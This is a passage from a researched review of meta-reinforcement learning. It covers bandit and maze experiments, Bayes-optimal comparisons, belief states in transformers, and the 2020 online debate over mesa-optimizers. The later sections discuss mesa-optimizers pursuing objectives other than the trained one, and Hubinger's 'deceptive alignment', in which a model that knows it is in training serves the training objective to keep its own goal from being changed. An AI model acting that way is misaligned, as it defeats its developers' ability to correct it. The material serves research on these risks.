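- Trying the other arms one by one, and staying with the target once it turns up, yields 25, 21, 17, 13 or 9 if the target appears on the first, second, third, fourth or fifth pull. Each of these has a probability of 1/10. Half the time the target doesn't appear at all and the total is 5. The average is 8.5 + 2.5 = 11.

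The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and then pulled the target every time. Thompson sampling searched through the possible targets instead, even with correct information about how the payoffs were generated. It always pulls an arm that would be the best if its current guess were right, so it never pulls the eleventh arm, which is never the best. UCB did even worse because it tries every arm once before repeating any, even if it has already found the target.

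This experiment shows particularly clearly which information is in the weights and which is in the state. The eleventh arm's code was the same in every episode, so training could store it in the weights. The target's number changed between episodes, so the network had to keep it in its state for the remaining four pulls, until the reset erased it.

### Payoffs that change during an episode

In the bandits described so far, the payoffs stayed fixed within an episode, so old evidence was as useful as new. Wang and colleagues also trained an agent on two linked arms whose payoff probabilities changed as it played, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The agent received no signal indicating which kind of episode it was in.

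A standard model from psychology, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, shows why the speed of change matters. It updates an estimate of an arm's value after each reward:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The number α is a learning rate. If the estimate is 1 and the arm then fails twice, the estimate falls to 0.25 with α at 0.5, but only to 0.81 with α at 0.1. A high rate is better when payoffs change often, while a low rate avoids overreacting to bad luck when payoffs are stable.

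The trained agent had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling or a Rescorla–Wagner learner with the best fixed learning rate (0.5). To see whether the agent was adjusting its own learning rate, Wang and colleagues fitted the Rescorla–Wagner rule to its choices. The fit was better when the learning rate, α, could differ between blocks of episodes, and the estimated α was higher when payoffs changed quickly. The same analysis of a learner with a fixed rate found no such variation, so the method wasn't creating the effect. The fit improved further when they allowed for choices that the rule couldn't explain, so the rule only approximates what the network does.

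A follow-up paper, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018), used a task that alternated between stable and volatile periods. The network learned faster in the volatile periods, as human volunteers had done in an earlier experiment, and about 37% of its units tracked how volatile the payoffs were. The training algorithm's learning rate had been 0.00005, far below the rates the researchers estimated from the frozen network's choices. One rate scales changes to weights and the other scales changes to an estimate of value, so they measure different things, but the contrast shows that the inner learning need not closely resemble the outer learning that produced it.

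### Tasks with several steps

Pulling a bandit's arm doesn't affect which arms are available next. Duan and colleagues therefore generated small random worlds with ten states and five actions, in which each action brings a reward and moves the agent to another state with some unknown probability. Each attempt lasted ten steps. With ten attempts per world, the trained network collected an average total reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best established method and 100.1 for random play. With 100 attempts, it collected 1,913.7, less than the best established method's 1,973.9.

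Ten attempts give the agent 100 actions, an average of two for each combination of state and action, which is too few to estimate how the environment works. Duan and colleagues believe the network did well here because it started exploiting sooner than the other methods. It did worse than they did when given more attempts, which suggests that the outer learning had become harder, as it had with the largest bandits.

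Duan and colleagues also tested the method on mazes that the agent saw only through first-person images. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a target and lost 0.04 per step. During training, it had two attempts at each maze, with the walls and target in the same places both times. In 1,000 new mazes, successful attempts averaged 52.4 steps on the first try and 39.1 on the second. When the agent had five attempts, the last three averaged between 42 and 44 steps, so it retained most of the benefit but didn't improve further.

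The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again. In larger mazes than any in training, the second attempt was at least as short as the first in 71% of cases, compared with 92% in the small ones. Results varied greatly with the random starting weights, and these figures come from the best run.

Wang and colleagues describe a similar result from another group's navigation experiment. An agent with stacked LSTMs took about 100 steps to find a goal the first time and about 30 on later visits in the same episode. A network without memory didn't get faster.

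### Does the two-step agent plan?

Wang and colleagues borrowed another test from neuroscience, the two-step task. The agent chooses between two actions. The first usually leads to one state and the second to another, but a quarter of the time each leads to the other's usual state. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the more rewarding state changes between episodes.

The task distinguishes two types of reinforcement learning. A model-free learner simply repeats actions that led to reward. A model-based learner uses knowledge of where each action leads, so it can plan ahead. They differ in how they respond after a rare transition:

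| Last attempt | Simple model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, reward | Repeat the action | Repeat the action |
| Usual transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat the action | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat the action |

The trained agent showed the model-based pattern, although the algorithm that trained it was model-free. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) had already shown in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that an agent can make nearly the same choices without looking ahead, so the pattern alone does not establish that the network had learned to plan. For example, an agent can follow a fixed rule such as "after a reward in the left-hand state, choose the action that usually leads there". It can also keep a running estimate of which state is currently more rewarding, and always choose the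 same action when it estimates that a given state is the better one.

Wang and colleagues discuss this objection and suspect that their network works in something like this way. Each of the two actions had the same usual destination in every episode, so fixed rules of this kind would have worked throughout training. A later version of the task, in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021), occasionally swaps the usual destinations, so fixed rules stop working but a planner can adjust. The 2016 result therefore shows that the network used the task's structure, but not whether it planned.

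### Learning from a single example

The last experiment in this series used a task that the psychologist Harry Harlow gave to monkeys in 1949. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. The same object hid the food for several rounds, whichever side it was on, and then a new pair replaced the old one. After much practice, the monkeys guessed in the first round with each new pair and chose correctly in every round after that.

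Wang and colleagues replaced the objects with photographs on a simulated screen. The reward was 1 for choosing the right picture and −1 for choosing the wrong one. Each pair appeared for up to ten trials, with the pictures switching sides at random. The first choice is a guess with an average reward of 0, so a perfect player averages a total of 9 over ten trials. For the test, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and used 1,000 photographs that had not appeared in training.

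The successful agents chose the right picture in every trial from the second onwards, even if their first choice had been wrong. An efficient agent takes 20 to 30 steps to complete a trial, so the network had to retain which unfamiliar picture was right for at least that long. The rule that one picture stays correct could be stored in the weights, since it held in every episode.

Training often failed to produce such an agent. Even with the best settings, 43% of runs with two stacked LSTMs reached the highest possible performance, compared with 26% for a single LSTM. In Wang and Kurth-Nelson's version of the experiment, 14 of 50 networks fully succeeded.

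### A hypothesis about the brain

Wang and Kurth-Nelson proposed that the brain uses the same two levels of learning. In the standard theory, the chemical dopamine signals whether a reward was better or worse than expected, which strengthens or weakens connections between neurons. They suggested that dopamine trains a recurrent network centred on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, over many related tasks, and that the network's activity then carries out fast learning within each task. In six simulations with frozen weights, their model reproduced the broad patterns found in earlier human and animal studies, though they did not try to match the measurements closely.

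Later experiments support the division between slow and fast learning, but its location and training signal remain in dispute. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, blocked one major form of change in the connections of a prefrontal area in mice. This slowed improvement over 30 days of training but had no detectable effect on how experienced mice adjusted from one choice to the next. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, found that prefrontal activity in rats changed as the animals learned a new rule about rewards, but they did not examine the connections themselves. Lee, Hennig and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, found a similar shift from slow to fast learning in the amygdala, outside the prefrontal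 cortex. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, offer a rival account of the training. In their mice, stimulating or inhibiting dopamine neurons when the outcome appeared did not alter the next choice, which fits the idea that fast learning occurs through neural activity. But their model trains the cortex to predict the animal's next observation, and uses dopamine only to train a separate network that selects actions.

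## Comparing trained networks with the best possible learner (2020)

On simple bandit problems, the 2016 agents came close to the best possible average result. Ortega and colleagues explain why training should produce such results. Their argument is easiest to follow for forecasting, because a forecast doesn't affect what the network observes next.

### Why training favours the best forecast

Suppose the next toss will be heads with probability q, and the network forecasts heads with probability p. Its average loss on that toss is

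−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q. The loss is therefore lowest when the forecast equals the actual frequency of heads.

The network receives the tosses so far but not the coin's bias, so it has to make the same forecast in every training episode that begins with the same tosses. The frequency that matters is the share of heads that come next in all of those episodes, whichever coins produced them:

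P(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_θ P(θ | x_<t) × P(x_t | θ, x_<t)

Here θ is the task (the coin's bias), x_<t is everything observed before step t, and P(θ | x_<t) is the probability of the task given those observations. The result, called the posterior predictive probability, averages the forecasts for all possible tasks, giving more weight to tasks that fit the observations better.

Bayes' rule gives those weights, but nobody has to program it into the network, because the training episodes already contain the right proportions. For example, coins that favour heads produce heads-tails-heads more often than coins that favour tails, so they account for more of the episodes that begin with that sequence.

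If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the calculation takes three steps:

1. A coin with bias θ produces a particular sequence of n tosses, h of them heads, with probability θ^h × (1 − θ)^(n−h).
2. Averaging this over all values of θ gives h! × (n−h)! / (n+1)!, where h! means 1 × 2 × … × h.
3. The same sequence followed by another head has probability (h+1)! × (n−h)! / (n+2)!. Dividing this by the result of step 2 gives the probability that the next toss is heads, (h+1)/(n+2).

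This is Laplace's rule, the formula the coin counter uses. For heads-tails-heads, the probabilities in steps 2 and 3 are 1/12 and 1/20. Out of 120,000 training episodes, about 10,000 would begin with that sequence and about 6,000 of those would continue with heads, so a forecast of 0.6 for heads has the lowest loss.

Ortega and colleagues also give a limit on the extra loss from not knowing the task in advance, which applies when the possible tasks can be listed. Over a whole episode, the best forecaster's total loss is at most −log P(θ) higher than that of a forecaster who knew the task, where P(θ) is the task's share of the training episodes. With 16 equally common tasks, the limit is log 16, or 2.77, however long the episode lasts. For a task that made up one in a million training episodes, it is 13.8, and for a task that never appeared, there is no limit.

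In a bandit problem, training maximises reward instead of minimising log loss. A strategy with the highest possible average reward over the training tasks is Bayes-optimal by definition, so fully successful training would produce one. A different training target would produce a different strategy. Suppose the network learns to predict the actions of an expert who knows which arm is best. The network doesn't have this information, so its lowest-loss prediction gives each arm the probability that it is best, and choosing arms with those probabilities is Thompson sampling.

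### What the argument assumes

The argument describes the best network that training could produce, so it assumes that the network has enough capacity. Its memory must distinguish all the histories that call for different forecasts. For 20 coin tosses, there are 210 possible pairs of heads and tails counts before a forecast. If the order of the tosses mattered in every case, the network would have to learn to distinguish more than a million histories.

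The optimiser must also find suitable weights, which it failed to do for the 50-arm bandit in 2016. Finally, the tasks the network faces after training must come from the same distribution as the training tasks, because the training episodes determine how much each possible task counts.

Ortega and colleagues point out that the same process can happen without being planned. A long stream of data from a single source can bring a network with limited memory back to the same state many times. Each return works like a reset, so the stretches between returns resemble episodes with different tasks. Training on such a stream can produce a network that adapts, but its designers can't easily control what it learns to adapt to.

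### Comparing behaviour

Mikulik and colleagues tested the theory on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the best possible behaviour. The network predicted the next observation in ten of them. Three of these used coins, three used three-sided dice, and four used continuous quantities. The other four tasks were two-armed bandits.

Every episode lasted 20 steps. The LSTMs had 32 units for forecasting and 256 for bandits. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks for each task, each starting from different random weights.

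For the forecasts, they measured the difference from the optimal predictor with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the extra loss that a forecaster can expect from using its own probabilities instead of the optimal ones. If the optimal probability of heads is 0.6 and the network gives 0.5, the divergence is

0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5) = 0.02

Mikulik and colleagues added this up over the 20 steps and averaged the totals over 500 episodes. In bandit problems, different choices can be equally good, such as either arm on the first pull when both have the same prospects, so they compared average rewards instead of choices.

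By these measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal predictors and players. Networks with different starting weights behaved differently early in training but similarly by the end. They also performed well when episodes lasted 30 steps, ten more than in training.

### Comparing what the memories contain

Two systems can behave identically while storing different things. To compare memories, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of simulation from theoretical computer science. Machine A simulates machine B if there is a fixed way of translating B's states into A's states that meets two conditions:

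- **Matching updates:** translating B's state and then giving A the next input leads to the same state as giving B that input and then translating.
- **Matching outputs:** A's output from the translated state is the same as B's output from the original one.

A hypothetical recorder stores the full list of tosses and uses it to calculate the same forecasts as the coin counter. The counter can simulate the recorder, because every list translates into one pair of counts. The reverse isn't possible, because the state "two heads in three tosses" would have to translate into heads-tails-heads, tails-heads-heads and heads-heads-tails at once.

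An LSTM's state is a list of continuous numbers, so Mikulik and colleagues looked for approximate translations between its states and the optimal machine's. They reduced the LSTM's state, which had 64 numbers for forecasting and 512 for bandits, to its two to four main directions of variation. In trained networks, these directions captured 88% to 97% of the variation. They then trained a separate small network to translate between the two machines' states and tested it on 500 new episodes. They measured how far the translated states were from the real ones and how much the outputs changed when a machine used a translated state.

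Translating from the LSTM to the optimal machine worked well, and states and outputs differed only slightly in almost all cases. Translating the other way sometimes produced clearly different outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the LSTMs partly resemble the recorder. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the optimal machine the same counts, but they may leave the LSTM in two different states. A translator can return only one state for those counts, and training it to minimise squared error pushes it towards the average of the two, which may be a state the LSTM never enters.

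Ortega and colleagues had expected something like this. The training loss depends only on the forecasts, so it doesn't penalise harmless extra detail in the memory. The memory becomes a sufficient statistic, but not necessarily a minimal one, which would keep only the information needed for the forecasts. An LSTM's state may therefore contain details of an episode that can't be seen in its outputs.

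### A warning from untrained networks

In the bandit tasks, the states of untrained LSTMs with random weights often matched those of the best possible learner about as closely as the states of trained ones did. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect". A large random recurrent network is likely to reach a different state after every history, so a powerful enough translator can learn to recover each arm's wins and losses from that state, even though the network cannot make good use of them. A close match between states is therefore weak evidence that a network works like the best possible learner, unless the outputs and the reverse translation also match.

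In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) applied the test to a wider range of tasks and found the same effect. In one task, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points for opening the wrong door, gains 10 for opening the right one, and loses 1 for listening for an unreliable clue. In a harder version, the tiger can move.

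Kuo and colleagues compared two kinds of agent with nearly the same architecture. One learned from reward alone, like the agents of 2016. In the other, the recurrent part learned to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate network used its summary of past inputs to choose actions. Both came close to the best possible reward on most tasks, but the predicting agent's summaries were closer to the optimal ones.

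Only the predicting agent came close to the best possible reward on the moving tiger with the least reliable clues and on a version of the eleven-arm bandit in which one arm identifies the best of the others. The reward-only agent learned to pull the informative arm first but didn't use the information consistently. Prediction probably helps because it gives the optimiser a more direct signal about what the memory should contain.

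### Learning everything at once

If a trained network approximates Bayesian updating, its progress within an episode should differ from the progress of ordinary training. Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, compared ordinary networks training on a single problem with frozen LSTMs adapting to new problems of the same kind. He used three kinds of problem:

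- **Linear relationships:** each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and some combinations of inputs have much stronger effects than others.
- **Waves:** the unknown function is a sum of five sine waves with different frequencies.
- **Bandits with several situations:** there are five situations, each with a different best action out of five. The best action pays out 80% of the time and the others 20%.

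| Comparison | Ordinary training | Frozen LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn an effect 50 times weaker | 9 times as long | 1.05 times as long |
| Time to learn the highest frequency, compared with the lowest | 6.4 times as long | 1.5 times as long |
| Time to learn the last situation, compared with the first | about 400 times as long | 4.3 times as long |

In the bandit problem, an ordinary network that learns a good action for one situation starts to choose it more often in the others too, so it gets little evidence about the alternatives. The LSTM had trained on many problems in which the best action in one situation did not help predict the best action in another.

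For the linear relationships and the waves, Rabinowitz also calculated how a Bayesian learner would behave. It too learned all the parts of a problem together, as the LSTMs did. An LSTM trained on a single problem learned it in stages, so the LSTM's design doesn't explain the difference.

These results matter when someone has to use a system before it has finished learning. On a linear problem, an ordinary network stopped partway through training will have captured the strongest effects and missed the weak ones, while the frozen LSTM, early in an episode, will have captured a similar share of each. Knowing the typical mistakes of a half-trained network is therefore little help in predicting the LSTM's mistakes at that stage.

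### Memory as a belief about the task

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, propose that an agent's memory acts as a belief state, a set of probabilities for the situations the agent might be in, given everything it has observed. In their view, the main thing an agent of the 2016 type carries from one trial to the next is a belief about which task it faces.

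To test this, they trained a second agent whose memory they erased after each trial. From the second trial onwards, this agent received the task's identity as an input. If the ordinary agent's memory served mainly to identify the task, the two should perform equally well.

In a bandit problem where one of two arms always paid out, both agents guessed on the first of ten pulls and then chose correctly on the other nine, for an average reward of 9.5. In a corridor with a goal at one end, both searched for the goal in the first trial and went straight to it in the second.

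The result fits the proposal, but the tasks were too simple to test much of it. A single trial identified the task with certainty, so the memory only had to store one of two answers. The experiment cannot show whether an agent also stores intermediate probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the goal is on the left.

### Belief states inside transformers

Later researchers looked for such probabilities directly. Many used a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and produces a visible symbol at each step. With three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point according to Bayes' rule. For one much-studied process, the points from all possible histories form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales.

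*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that this fractal appears in the internal activity of transformers that have learned to predict the symbols. The researchers recovered it with a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the network's activations and so is much less powerful than the 2020 translators. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports a similar match in LSTMs and transformers but not in networks with random weights, which makes the reservoir effect an unlikely explanation.

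The match develops as information passes through the transformer. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), attention first combines evidence from past symbols, giving less weight to more distant ones. This produces a different fractal, and only the final layer's activity matches the exact beliefs.

More training improves the match, but only up to a point. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers for 10 million steps each, and their forecasts and internal beliefs both improved steadily. He then trained one transformer for 100 million steps. Sometime after the first 10 million, the error in its beliefs began to rise, then started to level off. A transformer of limited size can't represent the exact beliefs in this task, so training may settle on a close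 approximation.

Transformers can also represent beliefs in a simplified form. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combined the outputs of five hidden processes, each with three states, into a single stream of symbols. A joint belief about all five has 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10, and the trained networks used about ten. When the processes were linked, so that separate beliefs lost useful information, the networks still began with separate beliefs and gradually added dimensions.

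The evidence from ordinary-looking text is weaker so far. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write text while a hidden variable with eight possible values slightly altered its word choices. The variable changed about once every 20 tokens, each time to one of two neighbouring values on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer on the text and used a linear probe to estimate the variable's current value from the transformer's activity. The probe was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing.

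Much of that success came from recognising the current value. A transformer trained on text in which the variable could jump to any other value could not have learned the order of the ring, yet it reached about 52% on the same test.

In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.2, a pretrained language model, a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the distribution. Its internal activity varied smoothly along curved paths as the distribution's average and spread changed.

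When the average jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's predictions quickly moved to the new average. They became much more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Sarfati and colleagues could shift the predictions by altering the model's activity directly, which is stronger evidence than a probe alone that the model uses this information.

### Tasks outside the training distribution

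The best strategy for one set of tasks can work badly on another. Suppose every training coin has a probability of heads of either 0.3 or 0.7, and the network then receives flips from a coin that always lands heads. The best forecast for the training coins is always a weighted average of 0.3 and 0.7. A network that had learned this forecast perfectly would raise its estimate towards 0.7 as heads accumulated but never go above it, even though the new coin's probability of heads is 1.

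A real network may also handle unusual histories badly because they were rare in training. In this example, only about one training episode in 2,500 would begin with 20 heads in a row. Ortega and colleagues note that if a combination of input and memory never occurred in training, the network's response depends on how well it happens to generalise.

Rabinowitz found both abrupt and gradual failures. After training on waves that contained only the third, fourth and fifth frequencies, an LSTM didn't learn the other frequencies at all. In the linear problems, LSTMs increasingly underestimated effects stronger than 95% of those in training, but not unusually weak ones. Training on stronger effects raised this threshold.

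Alver and Precup use the idea of a belief about the task to explain a failure that other researchers had reported. An agent that had learned to make a simulated ant-like robot run forwards could not make it run backwards. Running backwards was not among the agent's training tasks, so, on their account, its memory had no suitable way to represent that task. This is plausible, but they did not examine that agent's memory.

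Agents can cope with smaller changes. Kuo and colleagues trained agents on the moving tiger with clues that were right 70% of the time, then tested them without further training on clues that were right 80% of the time. The predicting agent averaged −15.9, close to the best possible score, while the reward-only agent averaged −25.6. The agents differed in their training as well as in their memories, so the experiment doesn't show that more accurate beliefs caused the better result.

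## The 2020 argument over whether this counts as learning

The Bayesian account makes adaptation within an episode look like an ordinary result of training on varied tasks. In 2020, readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss AI safety, argued over whether this adaptation was also a warning sign.

The argument began when Adam Scholl posted notes on an interview with Matthew Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research and a co-author of the 2016 and 2018 papers by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues. By Botvinick's account, his group had trained a recurrent network on a series of related tasks and noticed that a second reinforcement learning algorithm had emerged inside it. Nobody had set out to build one. The group concluded that three conditions were enough to produce this effect:

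- The system has a memory.
- A reinforcement learning algorithm trains its weights.
- The training inputs come from a series of similar tasks.

Reinforcement learning isn't necessary for this inner learning, since the networks of 2001 and the coin predictors acquired it by reducing prediction errors. The 2001 researchers had also trained for it deliberately, so the effect was less new than it sounded in the interview.

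Scholl found the account alarming because of an idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself runs an optimisation process ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). Such a model could pursue an objective different from the one its developers trained it on. Scholl took Botvinick's story as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce mesa-optimizers.

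### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, answered that the result was basic reinforcement learning theory. An agent facing a new bandit can't observe which arm is best (partial observability), so its best policy has to depend on what it has observed so far. In Alver and Precup's two-armed bandit, for example, a policy that ignored earlier pulls would average a reward of 5 instead of 9.5. Any training that succeeds on this task will therefore produce a policy that uses its history.

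Shah compared this to a network that plays the video game Pong and has to look at the ball before moving the paddle. Few people would call that learning. But people do call the same dependence on observations learning when the task is a bandit problem, because researchers have long studied bandits as a problem for "learning algorithms".

Shah concluded that the experiments should hardly change anyone's mind about mesa-optimizers. An agent would adapt to new bandits whether it searched through possible plans or just kept a tally of wins, so seeing it adapt doesn't favor either explanation. If "mesa-optimization" means that the weights encode a search algorithm, the experiments were almost no evidence for it. If it only means that a policy adapts without gradient descent, he couldn't imagine an intelligent system without it.

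Scholl replied that the researchers knew machine learning well and still thought the result worth reporting, and that Duan and colleagues had also described their agent as a learning algorithm. Shah had no objection to that description, only to treating the result as a surprise, which Duan and colleagues had not done.

Scholl also cited the two-step task as a sign that the agent planned ahead. Planning would be good evidence of search, but fixed rules could have produced nearly the same choices.

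Another commenter suggested that the picture-choosing agent might follow a crude rule, such as choosing the picture that had recently given the most reward 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Someone replied that such a rule would be suboptimal, and that these networks seem to approximate Bayesian updating. The experiments by Mikulik and colleagues support that reply for simple bandits. But a network could keep accurate statistics and apply a fixed rule to them without doing any search.

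Hubinger agreed with Shah that the results weren't new and didn't reveal the network's internal structure. Scholl found this hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper, which had called the 2016 agents the closest that existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers.

Hubinger explained his position further in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP in February 2021. He defined an optimizer by its mechanism, as a system that is "internally doing some sort of search according to some objective". He again named Duan and colleagues' agent as the closest example, but said that researchers couldn't look inside such networks well enough to know whether they were searching. He guessed that most systems at the time were not.

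### Hubinger's argument about timing

Hubinger also argued that inner learning has to develop in some tasks, because the outer optimiser can adjust the weights only after the agent has acted. If the agent must work something out before it can act well, it has to do that itself.

In the eleven-arm bandit, for example, a first payment of 0.2 identifies arm 2 as the target, and the agent needs this information for its second pull. An optimiser that updates the weights only at the end of the episode is too late, and the target will usually be different in the next episode.

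One critic objected that an optimiser can also update the weights after every pull. Hubinger replied that it still has to wait for an action and its reward, and restated his argument in a more general form:

1. Suppose that every practical algorithm that comes close to the best policy has to perform some computation before it acts.
2. The optimiser can't perform that computation for the model, because it learns from each situation only after the model has acted in it.
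3. A model that comes close to the best policy must therefore perform the computation itself.

The critic accepted this reasoning but thought it explained less than Hubinger suggested. Learning normally means a lasting change that affects behaviour from the next step onwards. An optimiser that runs after every step could make that change in the weights before the next step. In the eleven-arm bandit, the network can record "arm 2" in its state after the first pull, but a weight update could also make arm 2 more likely on the second pull. Timing alone doesn't explain why the trained network uses its state.

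The critic's own explanation was that gradient updates are a poor way to track events within an episode. Each update changes the weights only slightly, and a small change in the weights may not correspond to a useful change of belief about the arms. A recurrent network can change its state in whatever way proved useful in training, including by a large jump after one payment.

The critic also proposed an experiment with MAML, a method that looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few gradient steps. Training a network without memory this way on many bandits would presumably arrange its weights so that ordinary updates could record payoffs efficiently. If that worked, it would suggest that the main obstacle to recording payoffs in weights is how the weights are arranged.

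Hubinger's strongest example was language modelling. To continue a passage well, a model has to infer what the writer is trying to do, and the optimiser can't update the model until after it has made its prediction. The critic conceded that this is learning in the everyday sense, especially if the passage introduces new mathematical definitions and requires proofs. It doesn't follow that the model contains a reinforcement learning algorithm, which was the original question.

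The disagreement was partly about the word "learning". Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper and lead author of the comparison with Bayes-optimal agents, thought the word had too many meanings and suggested using more concrete language. The critic wanted to avoid the word or reserve it for an optimiser's changes to the weights. Hubinger had deliberately left the term vague because his argument applies to any computation that must come before an action.

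Apart from the wording, there was little disagreement about the networks themselves. Their states changed during an episode while their weights stayed fixed, and the tasks rewarded this. Shah decided that his point about partial observability was the same as Hubinger's point about timing.

### Search and control

Abram Demski, who worked on the theory of AI agents, tried to make the question about mesa-optimizers more precise by distinguishing search from control. A searching system scores several options and picks one. A controlling system moves towards a goal without comparing options, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating below a set temperature.

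A searching agent and a controlling agent could behave the same way in the eleven-arm bandit. The searching agent might compare possible sequences of pulls and find that starting with the eleventh arm gives the highest expected total. The controlling agent could follow a rule, stored in its weights during training, to pull the eleventh arm first and then keep pulling the arm indicated by the eleventh arm's payment.

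Controllers sound less dangerous because they don't plan with a model of the world. Demski thought inner reinforcement learning made this less reassuring, since even such a controller could adapt to new situations and behave in ways its designers hadn't foreseen. He also thought that if improvement with frozen weights was a sign of inner learning in a game-playing agent, it was equally a sign of it in a text predictor like GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020.

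He then used a weather forecaster to show how gradually prediction can turn into something like learning:

- If rain always lasts exactly two days, the forecaster learns to expect a second rainy day after the first.
- If rain merely makes more rain likely, one rainy day improves its forecasts for the rest of the wet spell. This already looks like learning from a single example.
- If each further rainy day makes another more likely, its forecasts keep improving as the examples accumulate, although its weights are frozen.
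- If the pattern itself keeps changing, from alternating days to long wet spells to repeating sequences, a good forecaster has to adapt to so many regularities that it resembles a general learning algorithm.

The coin counter behaves like the forecaster with growing wet spells, since each further head in a row raises the probability it gives to another, but it needs only two running totals. Steady improvement with frozen weights can therefore come from a very simple mechanism.

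Demski still leaned towards a real, if fuzzy, distinction between a good model of familiar patterns and a general learning procedure. Shah thought the two differed in degree, like warm and hot water. The small networks fit Shah's view fairly well. The Boolean learner of 2001 could identify only the 16 functions in its code, while Kirsch and Schmidhuber's network, trained on handwritten digits, could also learn to classify clothing.

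Filan raised a different problem with the focus on search. A huge lookup table could list the choice a searching system would make in every situation, and it would be just as dangerous without doing any search. Hubinger answered that training is unlikely to produce such a table because it would need far too many entries. Search compresses the same behaviour into a short procedure, but needs more computation each time the system runs. If training favours simple models, he expected it to favour search, unless the network has very little time to compute. His argument depends heavily on how simple a search procedure is when written in a network's weights, which he admitted he didn't know.

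Demski first called the emergence of inner learning significant evidence that mesa-optimization was common, but after Shah's comments he called it only a small amount of evidence. Thinking about the gradual spectrum still made him expect more problems with models' objectives, which he had previously regarded as rare and unpredictable. Shah had never thought of them that way, so he had less reason to change his mind.

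### Two routes for information about the training objective

Hubinger had discussed a related question in July 2020 in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*. He imagined training a model to reach the exit of a maze, which was always marked by a green arrow. The model might instead acquire the objective of reaching the arrow. The two objectives lead to the same behaviour in training, but to different behaviour in a new maze where the arrow is not at the exit.

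He argued that, with enough varied training, a model has to find out what the training objective is. He described two channels for this information. In internalization, gradient descent gradually adjusts the model's own objective until it matches the training objective. In modelling, the model learns about the training objective from its input data, as part of its knowledge of the world. For example, a model in training to promote human values might learn a great deal about them from a Wikipedia page on ethics. Hubinger and his co-authors had drawn this distinction in 2019 and credited it to the researcher Paul Christiano.

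In an open discussion thread, a reader asked about the second channel and guessed that a large network's internal state changes as it processes text, so a network that reads about *The Lord of the Rings* could represent facts about it without gradient descent. Someone agreed and explained that gradient descent doesn't run within a single episode, but a recurrent network can work something out from its inputs, keep it in memory and act on it later.

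The reply describes within-episode adaptation well, but Hubinger's account has a further step. Knowing about ethics doesn't by itself make a model pursue ethical aims. In his account, gradient descent must still change the model so that its behaviour uses the knowledge, and this can happen in two ways. Under corrigible alignment, the model's objective comes to "point to" the relevant part of its knowledge, so that it tries to do whatever that part describes. Under deceptive alignment, the model keeps its old objective but works out that it is in training, and then serves the training objective to avoid changes to its own.

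Hubinger's ethics example also differs from the open-thread example in where the information is stored. A language model that learns to predict Wikipedia during training stores much of what it learns in its weights, through gradient descent. So "input data" can refer to two different arrangements:

| How the information arrives | Where it is stored | What gradient descent has to do | Effect of a reset |
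|---|---|---|---|
| Internalization | In the weights, as part of the objective | Adjust the objective itself | None |
| Reading during training | In the weights, as knowledge | Store the knowledge and connect behaviour to it | None |
| Reading during an episode | In the state or context | Train a rule for using such information in advance | Erases the information but leaves the rule |

The eleven-arm bandit is a small example of the last arrangement. An untrained network could receive the same informative reward and fail to use it.

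### How far the case for deceptive models depends on memory

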